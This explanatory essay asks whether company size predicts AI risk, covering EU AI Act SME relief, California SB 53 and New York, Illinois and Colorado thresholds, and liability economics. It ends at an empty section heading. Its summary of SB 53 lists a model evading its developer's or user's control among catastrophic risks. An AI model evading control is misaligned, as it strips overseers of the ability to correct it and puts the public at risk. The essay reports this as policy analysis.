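# Does Company Size Predict the Risk of the AI Systems a Company Builds?

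## What is being predicted, and what would count as a good prediction?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) lift or lighten a duty for companies below some line of headcount, revenue or balance sheet. Defenders of these size exemptions usually point to the cost of compliance, but they often also assume, without saying so, that small companies build less dangerous systems. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, had 30 employees when it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a language model that anyone can download. VentureBeat reported that Trinity scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of how well a model carries out tasks on its own, against 93.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading proprietary model. An imaginary retailer with 100,000 employees might have a handful of them trying out a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. An exemption based on headcount would free Arcee but leave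 the retailer with the full set of duties.

Trinity's score is not evidence that the model is dangerous. It also trailed Opus by 63.2 to 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and was not at the frontier. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) notes that just before two American releases in October 2026, more than 20 open models from Chinese companies were better than the best Western ones. Still, a staff of 30 had built a model far more capable than anything the retailer was using.

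### Measures of size

Headcount is the number of people a company employs, and revenue is what it earns from customers in a year. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes; laws that refer to it usually use total assets. Valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, most often at its latest sale of shares.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives examples of American laws outside AI that treat companies differently by size. Workplace safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Federal wage law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties, and banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision. EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) by its headcount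 and either its turnover or its balance sheet total.

A single company can rank very differently on these measures. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It had no revenue in February 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported that it was raising money at a valuation above $30 billion. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and hired just over 50 people but had yet to launch a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that, with Nvidia as a new investor, the company expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. Safe Superintelligence is therefore very small by headcount but very large by valuation, and it is also large by balance sheet until it spends its cash.

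Arcee shows a milder version of the same split. It had raised just under $50 million when it trained Trinity, and a few months later investors valued it at more than $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Its headcount also depends on whether partners' staff are counted. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) credits about 30 people at DatologyAI, which supplied training data, as many as Arcee itself employed.

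For the retailer, size can instead overstate the risk, because headcount and revenue describe the whole business, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on such measures can catch established companies in other industries that are "simply exploring the use of AI".

### Models, and how a company comes to have one

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers process huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

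By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. Trinity has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token, and VentureBeat put its training data at 20 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee paid $20 million for that training run, which lasted 33 days. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and California and New York law applies the term only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 60 times Trinity's figure.

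A company can also have a capable model without training one from scratch. Some developers keep their parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Open weights alone don't make a model open source, because the standard definition also requires a training-data recipe. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included one. Companies can still build on the parameters, and Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months.

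Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A firm with a few employees can use either method to offer a system whose abilities come mostly from another developer's spending. A regulator then has to decide whether to consider the size of the original developer or that of the company that modified the model.

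### Risk, and what to measure it per

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. For comparing companies, it helps to add reach, the number of people or organisations that use a system or are affected by it. Greater reach increases both likelihood and severity, because there are more occasions for something to go wrong and more people who could be harmed when it does.

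Two systems can have the same expected harm for very different reasons. Suppose people use a customer-service bot 10 million times a year, and each use has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody $1,000. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. Suppose also that a model has 50 users and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. Its expected harm is also $100,000 a year. Many governments would worry more about the second system, because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one very large one. Reach is a good guide to the bot's risk, but it is nearly useless for predicting the second system's risk because a single user could carry out the attack.

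A more capable model could cause worse harm, and someone who tries to misuse it is more likely to succeed. Safeguards make a system harder to misuse or less likely to cause harm, so two equally capable models can carry very different risks. A developer can lower the likelihood of harm by screening what users send or training the model to refuse certain requests. It can also limit the damage from a mistake by requiring human approval before the system moves money or changes files.

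Regulators cannot measure risk directly, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and consider capability a better one. They would in principle prefer to estimate risk directly, but judge such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Company size is less directly related to harm than either compute or capability. A large staff or income may help a company buy compute, and compute may help it build a capable model, but neither effect is guaranteed.

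A risk also has to be stated per unit of something. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and American aviation guidance limits certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. A national total would also depend on how many plants run and how many hours aircraft fly.

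The same holds for AI. A large developer with 40 fairly safe products may pose more risk than a startup with one hazardous product, even though each of the developer's products is safer. A thousand such startups may together pose more risk than the developer. "Small companies are less risky" could be a claim about the average system, the average company or the total risk from all companies of that size, and one of these claims can be true while another is false. A customer choosing a product cares about the risk of the system, but a legislator deciding whom to exempt needs the total, because the exemption would free all companies of that size from the duty.

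### Two reasons to exempt small companies

A legislator may exempt small companies because they can afford less or because they pose less risk. The first reason is largely arithmetic. A yearly safety audit that costs every company $500,000 would take 10% of revenue at a company with $5 million in revenue and 0.001% at one with $50 billion.

That calculation has nothing to do with how dangerous either company's product is. A firm that can't pay for an audit can still sell a system that needs one. Arcee spent $20 million of the roughly $50 million it had raised on one training run, so it must have had little left for compliance, whatever risk Trinity poses. The cost argument also has exceptions. A headcount rule would treat Safe Superintelligence as a small business, even though it could pay for many audits.

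Political language tends to blur the difference between the risk and cost reasons. Bommasani and colleagues describe proportionate regulation as matching obligations to risk so that organisations have the resources to comply, which combines the two. Their practical advice separates them. They consider a threshold based on headcount or revenue suitable for encouraging startups, but suggest preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities by classifying developers according to how their models perform in tests of those capabilities. Where only the cost reason holds, a government can also keep the duty in place and subsidise the audit or simplify the forms.

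### Misses and false alarms

Any threshold will misclassify some companies. A miss is a risky developer that the rule leaves out, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it covers. The retailer is a false alarm, and Arcee would be a miss if Trinity turned out to be hazardous.

A size exemption can produce many misses even when size is a strong predictor. Suppose a country has 1,000 small firms and 20 large ones, each with one AI system, and the law exempts all the small firms. If 1% of the small firms and 30% of the large ones build a hazardous system, 10 of the 16 hazardous systems are exempt.

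| | Hazardous system | Harmless system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms (exempt) | 10 (misses) | 990 | 1,000 |
| Large firms (covered) | 6 | 14 (false alarms) | 20 |
| All firms | 16 | 1,004 | 1,020 |

A large firm is 30 times as likely as a small one to have built something hazardous, so size is very useful for predicting whether a single firm has done so. Yet the exemption misses 10 of the 16 hazardous systems, or 62.5%, because small firms are so numerous here that their low rate produces more cases than the high rate among the few large firms. People easily confuse the 1% chance that a small firm is hazardous with the 62.5% chance that a hazardous firm is small.

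The exemption can still be reasonable, depending on how much harm the systems could do. An inspector would find a hazardous system at about one in three large firms but only one in 100 small ones. If a visit costs $100,000, finding each hazardous system costs about $333,000 among large firms and $10 million among small ones. It would be worth spending $10 million to find a system that might help somebody cause an epidemic, but not one that might defraud a few hundred people.

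The result also depends on the example's assumptions about harm and the number of small firms. The example treats all hazardous systems as equally harmful. If the average hazardous system from a large firm did 15 times as much harm as one from a small firm, perhaps because it reached more people, the exemption would miss only 10% of the total harm. If there were 100 small firms instead of 1,000, the exemption would miss one of seven hazardous systems. Judging a real exemption therefore requires knowing the rate of hazardous systems in each group, the number of firms in each, and the harm that a typical hazardous system does.

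A proxy must also be usable. Bommasani and colleagues ask when a regulator can know a quantity, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Company size does well on all three because a company knows its headcount and revenue before it trains a model, and others can verify them from payroll and tax records. Test results are available only once a model exists, and reach is known only after release. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law applies to them may all decide that it does not, a problem Bommasani and colleagues note in an earlier New York AI law.

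### The evidence that would settle it

Filling in the table with real numbers would require a register of AI developers of every size that records what their systems can do, which safeguards they have, how many people they reach and what harm followed. No public register holds all of this. For harm, the nearest substitute is a collection of incidents such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which relies mostly on press reports, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Journalists probably write more readily about famous companies, which would inflate large companies' share of recorded incidents. Compulsory reporting might help, though Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

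Capability and reach are hard to observe as well. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is using it, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released. A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of the most severe harms is low, because a catastrophe with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year will almost certainly not appear in a few years of data.

Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless advise against general thresholds based on properties of the developer, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. They name the Chinese company DeepSeek, and add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by measures such as headcount. These cases are good evidence that a size exemption can miss important developers. But Bommasani and colleagues chose them for their prominence, so the cases don't show how often small firms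 in general build such models.

A random sample would avoid that bias, but it would have to be large. In the invented country, a researcher who tested 100 of the 1,000 small firms would find one hazardous system on average, and would find none about a third of the time.

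## Which AI laws go easier on small companies, and where do they draw the line?

The European Union and three American states have AI laws that treat companies differently by size. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by purpose, then gives companies with fewer than 750 employees simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. California, New York and Illinois regulate only developers of frontier models, and impose their strictest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state laws don't apply to Arcee or the imaginary retailer, because neither has trained a frontier model.

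### How the EU decides which companies are small

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, takes its definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) from a 2003 European Commission recommendation. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million on its balance sheet. Because only one of the financial limits has to be met, a laboratory without customers can qualify even with billions in the bank. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would probably qualify based on its headcount and turnover.

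The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, added small mid-caps to the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines a small mid-cap as a company that is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

A company's size category can depend on who owns it. Under the 2003 recommendation, two companies are "linked" if one controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes. They are "partners" if one holds at least 25% of the other without controlling it. A company has to add all of a linked company's staff and finances to its own, but only a share of a partner's, in proportion to the stake.

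If a corporation with 2,000 employees buys 60% of an AI startup with 100, the startup legally counts as having 2,100 employees. If the corporation buys only 30%, the startup adds 30% of the corporation's employees, or 600, and counts as having 700, which is still too many for an SME. Venture capital funds, universities and certain other investors can hold 25% or more without becoming partners, provided they don't take control, so a startup funded by venture capital usually remains an SME. A company that grows past a limit on its own keeps its old status until it has exceeded the limit two years in a row.

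### What the EU relief changes

Most of the relief concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. They include systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The maker's size does not affect the classification. A ten-person firm's software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a retailer's chatbot that gives opening hours is not.

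The provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the 2026 regulation, an SME or small mid-cap can use a simplified form, which the Commission must design. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk products before sale, must accept the form. The company must still supply every element on the Act's list, including its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

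Providers also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, data handling and incident reporting. They can scale these procedures to their size but must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that the Act requires. SMEs can also follow some parts of the system in a simplified way. Before July 2026, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, had this option, and small mid-caps still do not have it. Nor do SMEs that have a partner or linked enterprise. A startup with a 30% corporate shareholder would therefore have to follow the ordinary rules even if the combined headcount stayed below 250.

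Small companies also get priority access to some regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The 2026 regulation allows the EU's AI Office to open another at EU level, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. A company that follows its testing plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox.

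White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) concludes that the simplified route leaves many of the substantive requirements in place and mainly makes it easier to show compliance. The difference is small for now anyway, because the 2026 regulation postponed most high-risk duties for companies of every size. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

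### Lower fines, but the same bans

The AI Act reduces SMEs' maximum fines much more than their paperwork. For each type of infringement, it sets a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. A large company's maximum fine is the higher of the two, and an SME's is the lower. The figures are €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other infringements, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The 2026 regulation extends the SME rule to small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

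Three invented companies show the effect:

| Maximum fine | SME, €10 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | Large company, €1 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €0.7 million | €35 million | €70 million |
| Breach of high-risk duties | €0.3 million | €3 million | €30 million |
| False information to authorities | €0.1 million | €1 million | €10 million |

For a banned practice, the small mid-cap could be fined up to 35% of a year's turnover and the other two companies up to 7%. The SME's maximum of €700,000 is one-fiftieth of the small mid-cap's. An authority can impose less than the maximum, and member states must consider the economic viability of both SMEs and small mid-caps when they set penalties.

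The bans themselves apply to companies of every size. Two new ones apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks a ban by selling a system intended for either purpose, or a general image generator without reasonable safeguards against such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. A person or organisation using a system breaks a ban only by making such material with it.

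Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the system and the state of the art. The lawmakers list possible measures, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, classifying its output and detecting abuse. They do not set a lower standard for small providers. They justify the ban by the severity of the harm to victims and by how easily these systems "enable abuse at scale".

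By contrast, lawmakers justify the relief by the burden of compliance. In the sixth recital of the 2026 regulation (recitals set out an EU law's reasons), they write that small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar difficulties with administrative burden. They also want to soften the change in rules when a company outgrows SME status. They don't claim there that smaller companies build safer systems, and they call for relief that preserves the Act's level of protection.

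The lawmakers also weakened one duty for everybody, partly out of concern for small firms. The Act originally required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. One reason the lawmakers give is that the stricter duty added to the compliance burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises".

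### California's two lines

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

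The law sets one threshold for compute and another for revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning the developer does. A frontier developer is classed as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only a large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every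 three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must still publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or silence or punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

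The smaller developer's transparency report contains very little about safety. It gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company could publish all of this for a very capable model without revealing whether anyone had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

Enforcement is also weaker for developers below the revenue line. The section on civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not owe a penalty under that section. Its safety staff could still sue it for retaliation.

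### Why $500 million?

In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to a need to warn the public about risks from "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That explains the compute line well, since it leaves out companies behind the frontier. It does not explain the revenue line, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model.

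*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, explains the revenue line as a way to separate developers by their resources. It says the two tiers place stricter transparency duties on "better-resourced" developers and keep basic duties for all frontier developers. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions, so that "frontier developer" still refers to companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

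The $500 million revenue line was negotiated. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, and the committee lists the increase among amendments made to address opponents' concerns. Other such amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) below the compute line. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments.

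A developer earning $300 million a year would have had to publish a safety framework under the earlier version but not the final one. According to the analysis, the change was made because of opposition, not because of any evidence that frontier models from companies earning between $100 million and $500 million are safer.

The California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then require more legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so any response to a newly dangerous group of small developers would have to go through the legislature.

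### Whose revenue counts

SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A large corporation therefore cannot avoid the upper tier by moving its AI work into a new subsidiary with no revenue. The revenue can come from any business, so a large supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count as a large frontier developer from the start.

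Under California's law, even a rich investor is not an affiliate unless it controls the company. Under the EU's rule, a 25% corporate stake can be enough to change a company's category. California also doesn't count money raised from investors as revenue. If Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion, trained a model above the compute line before it had significant sales, it would have only the basic duties under California's law. Nvidia's investment in the company would change that only if it gave Nvidia control.

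The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earned $100 million in one year and $3 billion in the next would stay in the lower tier throughout the second year.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, that version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and instead uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

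The change from total spending on computing to annual revenue matters most for developers that spend heavily before they earn anything. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on training frontier models and had no sales would have been subject to all the duties in the June 2025 bill, but under the final act it is a smaller frontier developer. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, also used a figure of $100 million, but for the cost of training a single model. The three $100 million thresholds would therefore have covered different companies.

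The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets basic duties close to California's. All frontier developers must publish the short transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when doing academic research, whatever their size.

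Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, as in California, and file a disclosure statement every two years. Those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Large frontier developers also share the cost of the new state office that administers the act, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the main penalty provision covers only large frontier developers.

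Wiley Rein attributes the new definitions to an effort to bring New York's law closer to California's. The similarity makes compliance easier for companies operating in both states, but it also means New York adopted a revenue figure that California had settled on under pressure from opponents. New York's office can at least add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, a power California's legislature did not give any agency.

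Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as largely modelled on the other two and the first to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that its compute and revenue thresholds are the same as theirs.

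The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires a large frontier developer, from January 2028, to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that crosses the revenue line later gets 90 days before the audit duty begins.

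In Illinois, a smaller frontier developer must file a short, seven-item transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't need an audit. Exempting smaller developers because of cost is easiest to justify for audits, which require paying outside experts every year, whereas the transparency report takes almost no work. But an audit is one of the few ways to find out whether a developer follows its own safety rules, and a company with $400 million in revenue could probably afford one.

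A federal law could replace all three arrangements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Wiley Rein notes that the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation instead of differing state laws.

### Lines that depend on more than size

Colorado's legislature passed a headcount exemption in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 24-205, then postponed the law in 2025 before its duties began. The law covered AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. As passed, it exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from running a risk-management programme, carrying out impact assessments and describing their systems on their websites. They still had to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating, and tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them.

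To qualify, a deployer with few employees also had to avoid training the system on its own data, use it for purposes the developer had disclosed, and give consumers any impact assessment the developer had completed. These conditions make sense as a judgement about risk. A small landlord that uses a screening product as sold can rely on the developer's checks, but one that retrains the product on its own past decisions may introduce discrimination that those checks could not have found. Small developers received no equivalent exemption.

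Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea. A tiny company with a free app can therefore be covered because of its user numbers alone. The act's safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10^26 training operations, regardless of the company's revenue.

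### Cost or risk?

The table separates thresholds that lawmakers justified by burden or resources from those tied to something that could affect harm. It includes the state compute threshold, which is not a size exemption, for comparison. The last column marks cases where lawmakers' reasons have to be inferred from a rule's design or from the law it copied.

| Law and line | What companies below the line are spared | What they still owe | Basis for the line |
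|---|---|---|---|
| EU, SMEs: under 250 staff, with turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million | Full-length documentation, parts of the quality system, higher fine caps | The substance of the high-risk duties; all bans | Cost |
| EU, small mid-caps: under 750 staff, with turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million | Full-length documentation; higher fine caps, except for banned practices | The substance of the high-risk duties; all bans | Cost |
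| California, frontier developers with revenue up to $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries, civil penalties | Short transparency report, incident reports, honest statements, whistleblower protection | Cost; opposition pressure raised the figure |
| New York, same revenue line | Safety framework, ownership disclosure, fees, main civil penalties | Short transparency report, 72-hour incident reports, honest statements | Alignment with California; cost by inference |
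| Illinois, same revenue line | Safety framework, yearly audit | Short transparency report, 72-hour incident reports, honest statements | Cost, inferred from the California model |
| California, New York and Illinois: models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, at companies of any size | All duties on frontier developers | Nothing under these laws | Mainly risk, with cost also cited in California |
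| Colorado, as passed in 2024: deployers with under 50 staff that meet conditions on data and use | Risk programme, impact assessments, website statement | Reasonable care, notice to people affected | Cost and risk, inferred from the conditions |
| South Korea, foreign companies below all the revenue, sales and user lines | Local representative | Safety duties for models at or above the compute line | Cost and reach, inferred from the measures used |

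## Why might a company's size affect how dangerous its products are?

Lawmakers in the EU and California set size thresholds mainly because of cost, but economists have also studied whether a firm's size affects how much care it takes. Some of their arguments imply that small firms are more dangerous, and others that large firms are. Evidence from oil drilling and chemical manufacturing suggests that small firms can be more hazardous, especially when they can't pay for the damage they do, although several results suggest otherwise.

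### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If its product does $100 million of damage and it has $5 million, it goes bankrupt, and its victims or the public bear the other $95 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because it can't pay the full court judgment against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a mathematical model to work out how this limit on losses affects a firm's behaviour.

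Suppose a precaution costs $0.5 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A firm with $1 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it takes the precaution to save $1 million in expected liability. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it would save only 1% of $5 million, or $0.05 million, and it skips the precaution.

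Let x be the cost of a firm's care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and L the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x)L is smallest. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. The fewer assets the firm has, the less it spends on care, and below some level of assets it spends nothing.

Shavell also found that judgment-proof firms take on too many dangerous activities. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it ignores any losses above $100 million.

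The legal rule also affects how large a firm must be before a precaution is worth taking. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the example, a firm needs at least $50 million in assets before the precaution pays for itself under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, taking it removes the firm's entire 2% chance of having to pay, so $25 million in assets is enough. The firm with $5 million would still skip it, since it would save only $0.1 million.

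Insurance could solve the problem, but firms that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause have the least reason to buy it. If the firm with $5 million insured itself for the full $100 million, 95% of its premium would cover losses it would never have paid. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads firms to take proper care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, an insured firm may take even less care than before, because it no longer risks its own assets.

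Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out some firms that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might have an expected accident cost of $100,000 but a worst case of several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who has less than that but could easily afford the expected cost.

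Richer firms are not always more careful, even in theory. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) describes two later models in which the link between wealth and care is less clear. In Beard's 1990 model, the size of the damage varies, and a firm pays for precautions partly with money it would lose anyway if it went bankrupt, which makes care cheaper for a firm that is likely to fail. In Larson's 1996 model, care rises with wealth only in industries so hazardous that any accident would put the firm out of business.

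### Other reasons on each side

Small firms may not employ anyone who knows how to prevent the harm. *Small Firms and Superfund*, an article about American hazardous-waste law, lists a lack of legal and engineering staff among the special problems small firms have with environmental rules. A specialist's salary, like an audit fee, also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's.

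Lack of time can have the same effect. A startup that has $3 million and spends $500,000 a month has six months to find customers or new investors, and two more months of testing would use up a third of that. An established company could pay for the delay with sales of its other products. It also has more business to protect. A scandal that drove away 5% of customers would cost $2.5 billion a year at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but only $250,000 at one with $5 million.

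The main reason to worry more about large firms is that their products reach more people. If a product harms enough of them, even a rich company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages it owes. Shavell notes that spoiled food or a drug with harmful side effects could cost even a large enterprise everything it owns.

Large organisations are more complex. Five teams form 10 pairs that can affect each other's work, but 50 teams form 1,225, and each team can easily assume that another has checked for a problem. In a firm of ten people, whoever notices a fault can probably speak directly to the person who decides whether to sell the product.

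Finally, a large firm may be able to weaken the rules that apply to it. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that American states with more large mining operations were less likely to adopt strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste, although the association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They suggest successful lobbying as one explanation.

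### When Texas made drillers buy insurance

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy a bond, a kind of insurance that covers environmental damage when the producer can't afford to pay for it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to test whether bankruptcy protection had been making small producers careless. Starting in March 2002, firms had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them, and Boomhower could compare firms already covered with those not yet covered.

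The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives results by firm size. An orphan well is one that a departing firm leaves unsealed.

| | Smaller producers | Largest fifth of producers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry, year before the rule and year it took effect | 16.5%, then 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0%, then 7.1% |
| Orphan wells per lease at departing firms, three years before and after bonding was complete | 0.089, then 0.029 (smallest four-fifths) | 0.017, then 0.010 |

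Orphan wells fell by about two-thirds among smaller producers, while the drop among the largest fifth was too small to distinguish from chance. Violations of water-protection rules also fell noticeably among small drillers but barely changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from better practices, and some came from the worst small firms leaving and larger firms with better records taking over much of their production.

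Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig across the state, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so these figures don't show whether small producers accounted for the fall.

The Texas results are strong evidence for Shavell's argument, because small firms changed their behaviour when they could no longer leave others to pay for the damage. They also show that a government can address the problem by requiring small firms to carry insurance, which is the opposite of exempting them. But many of the firms Boomhower counts as large would be SMEs under EU law, because a producer needed only about $1 million in annual revenue to be in the top fifth of the industry.

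### Mixed results from chemical spills

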